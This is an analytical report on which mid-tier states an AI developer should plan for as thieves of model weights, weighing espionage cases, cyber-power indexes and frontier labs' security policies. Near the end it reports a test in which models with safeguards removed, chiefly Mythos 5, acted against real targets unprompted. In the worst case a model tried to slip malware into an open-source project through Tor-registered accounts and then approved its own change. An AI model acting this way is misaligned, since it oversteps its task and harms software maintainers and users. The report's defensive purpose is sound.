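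The same objective is also a poor guide to the risk of theft. Vietnam ranks third for commercial intent, behind China and Russia, but 29th for commercial capability and 19th when the two are combined. The index counts technology companies and innovation as capabilities, so a weak technology industry lowers a country's score. But high intent combined with a weak industry is a reason for more concern about theft.

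Israel's ranking is even odder, at 19th overall and 23rd for offensive capability, while Brazil is 9th. Voo and colleagues acknowledge that the index underrates states that keep their capabilities secret, and say they suspect Israel is one.

| State | IISS assessment | Harvard index, overall (of 30) | Harvard index, offensive capability (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Third tier (2021) | 8th | 7th |
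| Turkey | No world-leading strength (2023) | 23rd | 19th |
| Pakistan | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| India | Third tier (2021) | 26th | 24th |
| United Arab Emirates | Potential not yet fulfilled (2023) | Not covered | Not covered |
| Saudi Arabia | Potential not yet fulfilled (2023) | 21st | 30th |
| South Korea | Not covered | 7th | 4th |
| Israel | Second tier (2021) | 19th | 23rd |

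The Harvard researchers had no figures for the military cyber staff of Vietnam, India or Saudi Arabia, so they estimated the numbers from similar states or related indicators.

The index is also four years old. In 2025 the Belfer Center listed it among its past projects when it released a different product, the *2025 Cybersecurity Strategy Scorecard* (2025). The *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, is a newer global comparison, but it measures commitments to cybersecurity, using data that officials in each country collect. It indicates how seriously governments take defense and doesn't measure economic espionage.

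*The Cyber Arms Watch* is more relevant because it has entries on all eight states in the table and compares the offensive capabilities each government claims with those others think it has. However, perceived capability depends on reputation, so others may underestimate a state that has never been caught.

### Counting known attacks

Incident databases avoid the problem of policy documents because they list what hackers have done. The Council on Foreign Relations' tracker, which has an entry on the BMW intrusion, records publicly known operations attributed to a state. The Harvard index draws on this tracker and a Center for Strategic and International Studies database of incidents that cost more than $1 million.

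Counts from these databases mostly reflect who investigates intrusions and who is willing to discuss them, so they have the same gaps as security companies' telemetry. More skilled hackers also appear less often, since victims don't report intrusions they haven't noticed.

The tracker doesn't help much with measuring skill either. Voo and colleagues recorded only whether an attack occurred, so a crude phishing email counted the same as a zero-day exploit. They concluded that nobody could measure the technical complexity of attacks from public data. Complexity would be an imperfect guide to skill anyway, because spies use only as much skill as the target requires.

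A global financial institution asked a team of students at Columbia SIPA to identify emerging cyber powers, a task similar to an AI developer's. The students consulted five rankings, chose the Gulf states, India and Vietnam, and then worked out each state's interests and when it might attack a bank. This analysis of interests and likely circumstances is the most useful part for a company, and rankings can't provide it.

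### The Australian studies of economic espionage

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), which publishes The Strategist, has studied the narrower question of which states steal from businesses. *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes*, the first report in its series, analyzes public records of spying on commercial targets. ASPI's online *Repository of Cases* contains the cases its researchers consider most probable.

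Of the 16 cases in the collection, 13 involve hackers linked to or based in China. Iran, North Korea and Vietnam account for one each, and Vietnam's is the set of APT32 intrusions that FireEye described in 2017. Pakistan, Turkey, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Israel do not appear as perpetrators.

ASPI scores each case out of 12, with up to three points for each of four things:

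1. how far the victims were private organizations
2. how clearly the hackers wanted commercial data
3. the group's history of economic espionage
4. evidence that the stolen data helped the state's own businesses

APT32 gets 10, which is too generous. Full marks on the second item imply that commercial data was known to be the main target, but the same entry lists the stolen assets only as "possibly intellectual property". FireEye had also said that the motive varied and was sometimes unknown. APT32 outscores two cases that led to American indictments and received 9 points each: the Chinese military's long campaign against at least 141 organizations, and the theft of more than 31 terabytes of academic data and intellectual property by Iran's Mabna Institute. The score depends much more on how closely a case resembles economic espionage than on the strength of the proof.

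No case in the collection, including the thirteen Chinese ones, gets the full score on the fourth item, because ASPI found no concrete evidence that stolen data reached a business in the hackers' home country. The closest is the Iranian case, in which two websites sold stolen research to customers in Iran. Since evidence of a handover is missing even for China, the country most often accused of industrial theft, its absence for Vietnam or Turkey is only weak evidence that no handover took place.

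ASPI's other main argument is that state hackers have increasingly targeted companies and universities in emerging economies. The Strategist reports that operations against private firms have quadrupled since 2015, though some of that growth probably comes from better detection. The Strategist's *Silence as strategy* also says that state-sponsored spies targeted 3.6% of the world's companies and universities in 2014, and that the figure had nearly quintupled by 2020. This claim needs correcting, because it would mean millions of companies. The article is about Southeast Asia, so the 3.6% is more likely the region's share of the known targets.

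Priyandita and Hogeveen (2025) examined how well emerging economies are prepared in *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes*, a sequel to a report with the same main title. ASPI's *Country Profiles* rate eleven of these economies, including Brazil as "highly vulnerable" and Argentina as "moderately vulnerable". They profile Vietnam as a victim, since Chinese groups have attacked its companies too. Officials in a state that both steals and is stolen from may consider their own hacking a fair response.

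ASPI's silence about the other candidates is weak evidence in their favor. The project concentrates on the Indo-Pacific and Latin America, so it would largely miss Turkish or Emirati hacking in the Middle East. The US State Department funded the 2025 report and may have been more interested in China than in American partners such as Israel or South Korea. For these states, individual operations are a better guide than any of the collections.

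### India

IISS found that India has good intelligence reach in its own region but relies on partners, including the United States, for wider insight. Greg Austin, who led the institute's cyber program, told The Indian Express that India's capabilities were focused "principally on Pakistan", according to ThePrint. Three groups that researchers link to India have recently operated further afield.

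Kaspersky reported in March 2025 that the hacking group SideWinder had attacked shipping and logistics companies in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, and had shown growing interest in nuclear energy organizations. The hackers sent Word documents that exploited a Microsoft Office flaw dating from 2017. When security products began to recognize their malware, the hackers often produced a new version within five hours.

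The other two groups, Patchwork and Bitter, have both targeted Turkey's arms industry. The security company Proofpoint caught Bitter sending malware to a Turkish defense organization in November 2024. In July 2025 another company, Arctic Wolf, described Patchwork's attempt to hack Turkish defense contractors, including a maker of precision-guided missiles. Patchwork used an invitation to a conference on unmanned vehicles as bait.

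Like Transparent Tribe's attacks on defense contractors, these could be attempts at industrial IP theft or military spying. Military spying is at least as likely because Turkey is an important arms supplier to Pakistan. Neither company reported a stolen design. There is no comparable public case of any of the three groups searching a commercial technology company for its source code.

Most of this activity is at the OC3 level on RAND's scale. Bitter has occasionally operated above that level. In early 2021, the Chinese company DBAPPSecurity caught it using a Windows zero-day, although a government can buy such a flaw instead of finding it.

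### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates acquired much of its early hacking skill by hiring foreign operatives. Reuters reported in January 2019 that more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives had worked on Project Raven, a secret hacking program for the Emirati government. Its targets included human rights activists, journalists and rival governments. In 2016 and 2017 the team used a tool called Karma to hack iPhones. An operator entered a phone number or email address, and the tool could collect photos, messages and location data without the owner clicking on anything.

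Karma relied at least partly on a flaw in Apple's messaging system, and Reuters reported that the Emirates had bought the tool from a foreign vendor. In September 2021, three of the former operatives agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle American criminal charges. The program's known activity is surveillance. Its hackers exploited Apple's products, but the reporting does not describe them stealing the company's designs.

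Citizen Lab, a Canadian research center, first described the hacking group Stealth Falcon in 2016, when it was attacking Emirati dissidents and journalists. The researchers found circumstantial evidence linking the group to the Emirati government. In June 2025 the Israeli security company Check Point reported that the same group had used a zero-day in Windows against a Turkish defense company. The malicious file was a shortcut that opened a genuine Windows program but set its working folder to one on the hackers' server. The program looked there for a component it needed and ran the hackers' version instead.

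A Windows zero-day is a better sign of skill than the Output Messenger flaw that Sea Turtle used. Together, the two cases suggest that the state can mount operations in the lower part of OC4, at least when it's willing to pay. The Emirates may also have an industrial motive for attacking an arms maker, since Bazoobandi describes them as pursuing "technological sovereignty", along with Iran, Turkey and Saudi Arabia, and moving toward making their own weapons. That motive falls well short of showing that they have a record of theft.

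### Saudi Arabia and the Twitter employees

Saudi Arabia's best-documented operation against a technology company used insiders instead of conventional hacking. According to American prosecutors, people working for the Saudi government recruited two Twitter employees who could already see users' private data.

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's relationships with media figures in the Middle East. He received a luxury watch worth about $20,000 from a Saudi official in late 2014, followed by payments of at least $300,000. He looked up the email addresses and phone numbers of government critics. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer responsible for keeping the service running, looked at the data of more than 6,000 accounts over about six months, beginning in May 2015. Twitter confronted him that December and put him on leave, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day.

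A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, among other charges, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2024. A year later the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether San Francisco was the right place to try a separate charge, which concerned a false invoice that he gave the FBI and had created in Seattle. Alzabarah has not stood trial.

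The Saudis wanted to identify critics, and the case contains no evidence that they wanted Twitter's technology. But paying an insider would work just as well for stealing source code or model weights. RAND includes insiders at OC3, where an operation can cost up to $1 million. The known payments to Abouammo came to about a third of that. Saudi Arabia ranked last for offensive capability in the Harvard index, which would have been a very poor guide to the danger Twitter faced.

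Twitter's main weakness was that an engineer could open thousands of users' records he didn't need for his work. An AI developer can reduce the same risk by limiting which employees can read the weights and requiring a second person's approval to copy them. It can also investigate when someone reads far more data than their job requires. Stricter password checks would not have helped, because both men used their own passwords.

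### South Korea

Of the groups in this section, DarkHotel most resembles an industrial spy. Kaspersky reported in November 2014 that it had followed business executives through luxury hotels in Asia for years. The hackers got into a hotel's network and waited until a chosen guest logged in to the Wi-Fi with a surname and room number. The guest then saw an offer to update a familiar program, such as Adobe Flash, and the update contained a backdoor. Afterwards the hackers removed their tools from the network.

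The victims included senior people in electronics, pharmaceuticals, cars and defense. An executive's laptop could hold prices, contract terms and government contacts as well as product plans, so the choice of victims is better evidence of economic espionage in general than of design theft in particular. Kaspersky did not report what happened to the files. It found that the hackers spoke Korean, which fits either North or South Korea, though many researchers now think the South is more likely.

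The group was skilled enough to use a Flash zero-day in phishing emails and to forge digital certificates by working out the private keys of weak ones. These skills make upper OC3 a fair minimum, and lower OC4 is plausible given how long the hotel campaign lasted.

APT-C-60 is a newer group that ESET considers aligned with South Korea. In August 2024 ESET reported that the group had exploited a zero-day in WPS Office, a Chinese alternative to Microsoft Office that is popular in East Asia. The hackers sent a spreadsheet containing a picture of rows and columns with a hidden link, and clicking on the picture was enough to run their code. According to Japan's computer emergency response center, the group also posed as a job applicant in an email to a Japanese organization that month. The same approach could work against AI developers, which receive many applications and whose recruiters have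 to open files from strangers.

South Korea ranks 3rd for commercial capability in the Harvard index because it already has a strong technology industry. Glitz and Meyersson found in East Germany that an industry close to the technological leaders can make the most of stolen information. South Korea could therefore use an AI developer's know-how better than most other candidates. But it has a lot to lose from a quarrel with the United States, and neither group is publicly known to have stolen from an American technology company.

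### Israel

By most accounts Israel is too capable for the middle tier. Rodman's book review *Israel and the Cyber Threat* describes it as a medium power in the physical world but a first-tier one in the cyber world. Researchers and journalists widely attribute Stuxnet to Israel and the United States. The malware, which came to light in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. It used four Windows zero-days and required detailed knowledge of the industrial equipment it targeted.

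Israel also provides the clearest example of a state breaking into a technology company to learn about its technology. In June 2015 Kaspersky announced that it had found intruders in its network. They had probably begun with an employee in one of its smaller Asian offices, and used as many as three zero-days. Their malware, Duqu 2.0, ran almost entirely in memory. If a restart removed it from one computer, the intruders could reinfect that computer from another. Kaspersky said that they had looked for information on its new products, including a secure operating system, and on its current investigations.

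Kaspersky did not accuse a country, but The New York Times reported in October 2017 that Israeli intelligence officers had been inside the company's network. The intruders were interested in its intellectual property, probably because spies want to know how a security company detects them. Spying for that defensive purpose would not be industrial IP theft, just as stealing a missile design to evade the missile would not be. The difference hardly matters to the company, because a competitor would want the same files.

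In 1996 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that agents of an ally it called Country A had allegedly stolen the plans for a classified reconnaissance system from an American company and given them to one of their own country's defense contractors. Press reports at the time identified Country A as Israel. The case is thirty years old and involved human agents rather than malware, but no public account of the other candidates in this section alleges every step from theft to delivery to a manufacturer.

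The Duqu 2.0 intrusion was at least OC4, and Stuxnet was probably OC5. A developer secured only against mid-tier states could not count on stopping either. It is unclear whether Israel would use such an operation to obtain model weights, since it has its own AI researchers and close ties to American companies, and can buy access to many of the best models.

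## Which states belong in an AI developer's mid-tier threat model

Israel and South Korea could probably break into many technology companies, but an AI developer doesn't necessarily need to plan for either by name. Developers' published security policies mostly sort attackers by skill and resources rather than nationality, so it's hard to tell whether they cover a country like Vietnam.

### Whom developers plan for now

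Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out the precautions that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, plans to take for each dangerous capability a model might have. It also sets out the precautions Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take. For models that could automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue that theft of the weights won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a "top-tier" state backs the thieves. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security close to RAND's SL4. It suggests the same level for models that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons. A system at SL4 would likely stop most operations researchers have linked to mid-tier states.

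However, Anthropic doesn't promise to reach SL4 on its own. For the weapons threshold, it plans only to keep protections at least as strong as its current standard, ASL-3. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest assessment, ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop those attackers.

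This wording doesn't make clear whether mid-tier states are covered. APT32 usually gets in by phishing, so much of its work would look like the corporate espionage that ASL-3 covers. The policy was clearer in May 2025, when Anthropic judged its security by whether it was "highly protected against non-state attackers". That version covered states' broad, untargeted campaigns but excluded state programs that specifically targeted the company. A Vietnamese or Emirati state operation aimed at Anthropic would therefore have been out of scope, even if it used ordinary methods.

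Google DeepMind also uses RAND's levels. The September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security ranging from about SL2, for models that could give serious help with a cyberattack, to SL4, for models that could fully automate AI research. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security controls for more dangerous models but doesn't match those controls to grades of attacker the way RAND's levels do. None of these policies names Vietnam, China, Russia or any other country as a likely thief of weights.

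An earlier version of Anthropic's policy came closest to describing a mid-tier state. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. The threshold covered the danger of such states using a model, but not the possibility that they might steal it.

Actual security may be lower than these policies recommend. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and working toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Research often aims much higher. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, for example, proposes SL5 facilities to protect trained models from the most advanced states. Mid-tier states are more capable than the criminals that developers prepare for now, but less capable than the superpowers that researchers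 hope to stop eventually.

### Five tests

A developer deciding whether to plan for a particular state can ask five questions:

1. Has the state shown that it can run the kind of operation a theft would need?
2. Has it attacked foreign technology companies before?
3. Does it have a reason to want model weights, given that it can download open models for free?
4. Does it have the chips and engineers to use them?
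5. What would restrain it, such as an alliance, trade it could lose, or lawful access to the same models?

An answer is "documented" if an investigator, company, court or government has published evidence for it, "inferred" if it follows only from related facts, and "unknown" if too little is public. The labels describe how well an answer is supported, not how dangerous a state is. For example, a documented alliance with the United States makes theft less likely.

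A state can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by collecting the model's answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of this, including Moonshot and DeepSeek. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in the copy. Collecting that many transcripts is much easier than stealing terabytes from a guarded server. But Anthropic expects weight theft to become relatively more attractive as developers close off distillation and check their customers more carefully.

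### Vietnam

Vietnam passes the capability test, though its capability is modest. APT32's known operations are mostly at OC3, with some reaching the lower part of OC4, and researchers have not reported it exfiltrating anything as large as a frontier model.

APT32 has a documented history of targeting foreign companies, including an attempt to steal trade secrets in the Cobalt Kitty campaign, but the evidence that it has targeted technology companies is mainly the malware that ThreatBook found. The group's experience planting malicious code on GitHub would be useful against an AI developer's staff.

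We can only infer why Vietnam would want model weights. In December 2024 the Communist Party's Politburo set the goal of making Vietnam one of Southeast Asia's three leading countries in AI research and development by 2030. Building a public product on a stolen model would be risky, since the developer might recognize its answers. The police or an intelligence agency would have more use for one, because they could sort intercepted messages or look for software flaws without a foreign company watching.

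Lawful access meets only some of that need. People in Vietnam can buy access to leading American models, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5, its most capable model for hacking at the time of release, only to invited organizations. Its public counterpart, Fable 5, has identical weights but comes with broader classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

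The best argument against this motive is that open models may be nearly as good. The same blogger considers the open model GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5, but offers no test results. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the lag between the best open and closed models at four to eight months. If a thief needs four months to get a stolen model working, as in the earlier example, the theft gives an advantage of zero to four months over open models. That is little gain for a year of hacking, unless the stolen model is unusually far ahead at something the state badly wants.

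Vietnam probably has the means to run a stolen model. FPT, one of its largest technology companies, announced a $200 million project with Nvidia in April 2024 to build AI data centers. An agency could run a stolen model on a tiny fraction of such a facility. There is no public evidence that the security services have reserved chips for this purpose.

Trade and export controls restrain Vietnam, but only to a limited extent. The United States is Vietnam's largest export market, and since October 2023 American rules have required licenses to ship leading AI chips there. A public accusation of stealing an American company's best model could cost Vietnam far more than the model is worth. But APT32 allegedly broke into BMW's network while BMW was licensing technology to VinFast, so a valuable business relationship evidently doesn't always stop the hackers. A government that thinks it can deny involvement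 may not expect to be punished.

On balance, Vietnam belongs in the threat model as a possible but unlikely thief of model weights. Among the eight states, only Vietnam's hackers have combined long intrusions at foreign companies with attempts to steal trade secrets and attacks on software developers. They are still more likely to target source code, staff passwords and the conversations of Vietnamese dissidents than weights.

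### The other seven states

The same five tests give more mixed results for the other candidates.

| State | Capability | Record against technology firms | Reason to want weights | Means to use them | Restraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Documented: OC3 | Inferred: lures built around an Indian startup | Inferred: military rivalry with India | Unknown | Inferred: fewer ties to lose |
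| Turkey | Documented: OC3, with one zero-day in a little-known program | Documented: IT and telephone companies, mainly to reach customers | Inferred: surveillance and its arms industry | Unknown | Documented: NATO membership |
| India | Documented: mostly OC3 | Unknown: reports concern arms makers | Inferred: wants national AI models | Documented: state-funded chips | Documented: extensive business with American AI firms |
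| United Arab Emirates | Documented: lower OC4 | Unknown: exploited Apple's products, with no reported theft from Apple | Inferred: wants its own technology | Documented: large chip approvals | Documented: depends on Washington for chips |
| Saudi Arabia | Documented for insiders, unknown for advanced hacking | Documented: user data from Twitter | Inferred: has a state AI company | Documented: large chip approvals | Documented: depends on Washington for chips |
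| South Korea | Documented: at least OC3 | Inferred: DarkHotel's victims, if the group is South Korean | Inferred: wants national AI models | Documented: large chip orders | Documented: military alliance |
| Israel | Documented: OC4 or above | Documented: press reports on the Kaspersky intrusion | Inferred: weak, given its other options | Inferred: strong researchers and industry | Documented: close American ties |

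The Gulf states have some of the most ambitious AI plans. An Abu Dhabi institute publishes the Falcon models, and in May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a very large AI campus there, with OpenAI as a partner in part of it. Saudi Arabia founded an AI company, Humain, the same month. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s to each of Humain and the Emirati company G42. Either country could easily run a stolen model, but both depend on the US government for more chips and would have a lot to lose if they were caught stealing one.

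South Korea and India could also use stolen weights. Nvidia said in October 2025 that more than 260,000 of its chips would go to South Korea's government and companies, and the government was already funding several teams to build national models. In March 2024, India approved a program worth about $1.25 billion that subsidizes researchers' access to chips. Based on Glitz and Meyersson's findings, both are the kind of country that would gain a lot from theft. But they can also buy access to the best American models and hire people who have worked on them.

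Turkey and Pakistan have AI plans, but their resources are less visible. Turkey published a five-year AI strategy in 2021. Pakistan set aside 2,000 megawatts of electricity in May 2025 for Bitcoin mining and AI data centers, and approved a national AI policy that July. AI data centers also need chips, and it is unclear how many Pakistan can get. But an intelligence agency would need only a few dozen chips, so this test can't rule out either country.

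The campaign reports on APT32 and on the other states' hackers do not describe an attempt to steal model weights. The nearest precedent for a state targeting an AI developer is probably still the Twitter case, in which Saudi Arabia wanted users' data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much more direct attempt by a criminal, a Russian-speaking hacker who attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The hacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, tried more than a dozen routes and failed. Developers are under little pressure to publish failed attempts, so the lack of reports about states is weak evidence that none has tried.

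### If capability or intent counts most

For each state, a developer can plan for theft of model weights, plan for theft of user data and lesser secrets such as source code and passwords, or decide that its general defenses are enough and the state needs no separate entry. The choice depends heavily on which tests it considers most important.

| State | All five tests together | Capability first | Intent first |
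|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Weights | Weights | User data and lesser secrets |
| Pakistan | User data and lesser secrets | User data and lesser secrets | User data and lesser secrets |
| Turkey | User data and lesser secrets | Weights | User data and lesser secrets |
| India | No separate entry | Weights | No separate entry |
| United Arab Emirates | User data and lesser secrets | Weights | User data and lesser secrets |
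| Saudi Arabia | User data and lesser secrets | User data and lesser secrets | User data and lesser secrets |
| South Korea | No separate entry | Weights | Lesser secrets |
| Israel | No separate entry in the middle tier | Weights | Lesser secrets |

The "capability first" column assigns weights to any state whose hackers have probably used a zero-day. This rule is crude, but most rules based on capability produce a long list too. They also don't account for insiders, such as those Saudi Arabia used at Twitter.

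The "intent first" column is based on what each state's hackers or agents have apparently tried to take. No state gets an entry for weights, because none of the eight has publicly shown an interest in them. Requiring evidence of intent is too strict for a new kind of target. Nobody had seen APT32 pay much attention to carmakers until shortly before it attacked them, and a developer that waited for proof of intent would probably not have it until it had been hacked itself.

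Weighing the tests together takes more judgment, and the Emirates is the hardest case. It has better hackers than Vietnam and far more chips, and it wants advanced technology of its own. The only reasons not to list it as a threat to model weights are that it has so much to lose and such good lawful alternatives to theft. If Washington cut off its chip supply, one of those restraints would disappear, but the Emirates would still have the chips it had already installed. A developer should then reconsider the Emirates immediately.

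Israel belongs with the strongest attackers, so it is not in the middle tier. India and South Korea are also left out, because their known hacking gives a developer little reason to add defenses beyond those it would adopt anyway.

### Whether AI tools are lifting weaker programs

All of these capability grades may be going out of date. If AI models can do much of a hacker's work, Pakistan's teams could soon do what only Israel's can do now. The evidence comes from laboratory tests, which measure what the models can do, and from observed attacks, which show how hackers have used them.

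In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, giving them internet access and removing normal safeguards. ai.rud.is reports that in ten runs the models took action against real targets outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, the model picked the wrong open-source project and tried to slip malware into it. It registered accounts through Tor, which hides a user's location, and submitted a genuine bug fix with a malicious program inside. It then used a second account to approve its own change.

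This was a supply-chain attack of roughly the kind that APT32 carries out, and nobody had told the model to attack that target. Vietnam's and Pakistan's hackers cannot use Mythos 5 with its safeguards removed, so the test is weak evidence of what they can do today. It is better evidence of how useful the stolen weights would be to them, because a thief would have the same unrestrained model that the Institute tested and could run it far more than 122 times.

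Observed attacks show what hackers have managed with the models they could get. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it considered Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude against about thirty organizations and broken into a few. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. Claude also made things up, such as passwords that didn't work. In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score, even though the hackers used about as many techniques as a typical medium-risk attacker. They stood out because they had built software that let the model carry out successive stages by itself.

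By September 2026, smaller groups were working in similar ways. Anthropic describes one French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organizations and got inside at least 14. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search security equipment for unknown flaws around the clock. One of the group's programs produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though Anthropic confirms only that the group validated several flaws in its own laboratory. The group scouted foreign governments but concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims in China.

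In another case, hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system. They spent several days taking it apart and worked out its design, parts and suppliers, along with details of an unannounced product. Anthropic says this group used AI throughout its operations. If AI can both help steal technology and explain it, countries with fewer engineers may get more from their thefts than East Germany's weaker industries did. They would still need machines and practice to manufacture anything.

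A frontier model's size also looks like a weaker defense against theft than it once did. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. Most reports on mid-tier espionage describe stolen emails and documents, which is no reason to think a state couldn't take a terabyte if it wanted to. A developer has to limit how fast data can leave its network. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte would take about eleven and a half days, which gives a security team time to notice.

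CyberScoop's headline *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* is only partly right about attacks on AI developers. RAND's OC4 category of attacker allows for a hundred people because the work includes recruiting spies and intercepting communications as well as hacking. An AI model can write a convincing email to an engineer, but it can't use a government's legal powers or threaten the engineer's relatives. AI probably improves a small state's hacking faster than it improves these other abilities, which some small states already have.

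There is also hardly any direct evidence from the eight states. Anthropic attributes none of its cyber case studies to hackers from these states, though it describes influence campaigns from Turkey, the Gulf and South Asia. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and it chose these cases because they were notable. Transparent Tribe's AI-written malware, the best public example from a mid-tier program, was plentiful but full of mistakes. It is reasonable to expect AI to lift these programs from OC3 toward OC4, especially in work that needs many hours of routine labor, but it is unclear how far this has already happened.

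### Why not ignore nationality?

A security engineer could reasonably object to naming states in a threat model at all. Servers don't detect an intruder's nationality, and controls that stop one OC4 operation should stop another. Attribution is slow and often wrong, and AI is making it harder. Anthropic says that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. On this view, a developer should plan for the strongest attacker it has the resources to stop, whatever country that attacker works for.

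The central protections for model weights are mostly the same whichever state is attacking. ai.rud.is lists ten of Anthropic's controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, a list of the programs allowed to run, and physical security keys. None of them needs a different setting for Turkey. A developer with good defenses against OC4 attackers would already have done most of what Vietnam's entry in the threat model requires.

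The number of likely attackers still affects how much those defenses are worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that each determined state has a 2% chance of stealing the weights in a given year. If three states try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 6%. If eight try, it is about 15%. A developer that counts only China and Russia will therefore underestimate its risk, even if it has judged each attacker's skill perfectly.

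Anthropic's own policy also depends on who the attacker is. Under it, security should match the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, and members of such a regime needn't treat each other as threats to their model weights. A developer following this advice would have to decide which countries' institutions belong in the regime, and that decision is as much political as technical.

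### Decisions that depend on the state

Some security decisions require naming countries, and the most important is probably where to put the model weights. AI companies increasingly run their models in data centers abroad, including in states on this list. OpenAI's partnership in Abu Dhabi gives the UAE a lawful supply of AI, which reduces its reason to steal. But if OpenAI runs its best models there, the UAE government will control the site, the police and the power supply around the weights, which can make theft much easier. Anthropic has warned more generally that its exposure grows as it uses new computing sites with uneven security.

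An office abroad raises a smaller version of this problem. OpenAI opened one in Seoul in 2025, and Anthropic chose Bengaluru for its first in India. Staff in a regional office rarely need to read the weights, so the company can keep that access elsewhere. Visiting employees can carry laptops that don't hold passwords for important systems. Hotels need particular care because DarkHotel attacked executives through hotel networks a decade ago, and the Russian group in Anthropic's report recently broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic.

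Suppliers are often an easier way into an AI developer than a direct attack. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, according to ai.rud.is. The key let them use an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, but did not give them any model weights. About 50,000 people at such vendors had worked with Anthropic's models over the previous year, and only the vendors had vetted them. A state interested in an AI developer could easily have someone among them. A developer should know which countries its vendors hire in and what each worker can access.

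Screening an AI developer's employees by nationality would be unfair, and at Twitter it would have missed Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen. The developer could instead offer confidential help to engineers whose families live under governments that might threaten them, and make it easy to report strange offers of consulting work. Anthropic (2026) has described plans for an insider-threat program that encourages such reports, and for fake model weights that raise an alarm when someone opens them.

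Anthropic's reasons for leaving insiders out of ASL-3 apply poorly to espionage. In May 2025 it excluded both sophisticated insiders and those working for a state, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that they didn't change the risk much. It was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. But a state that wants a model for itself needs only one employee to steal one copy, so the small number of possible thieves is less reassuring.

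An attacker's nationality matters most for user data, because each government wants to read its own critics' conversations. The developer can warn people whom a state is targeting, as Facebook did with APT32, and it can keep fewer conversations. Anthropic is moving toward storing conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. This should help it catch hackers who use Claude, but it also means that a hacker who breaks into its systems could steal a month of conversations.
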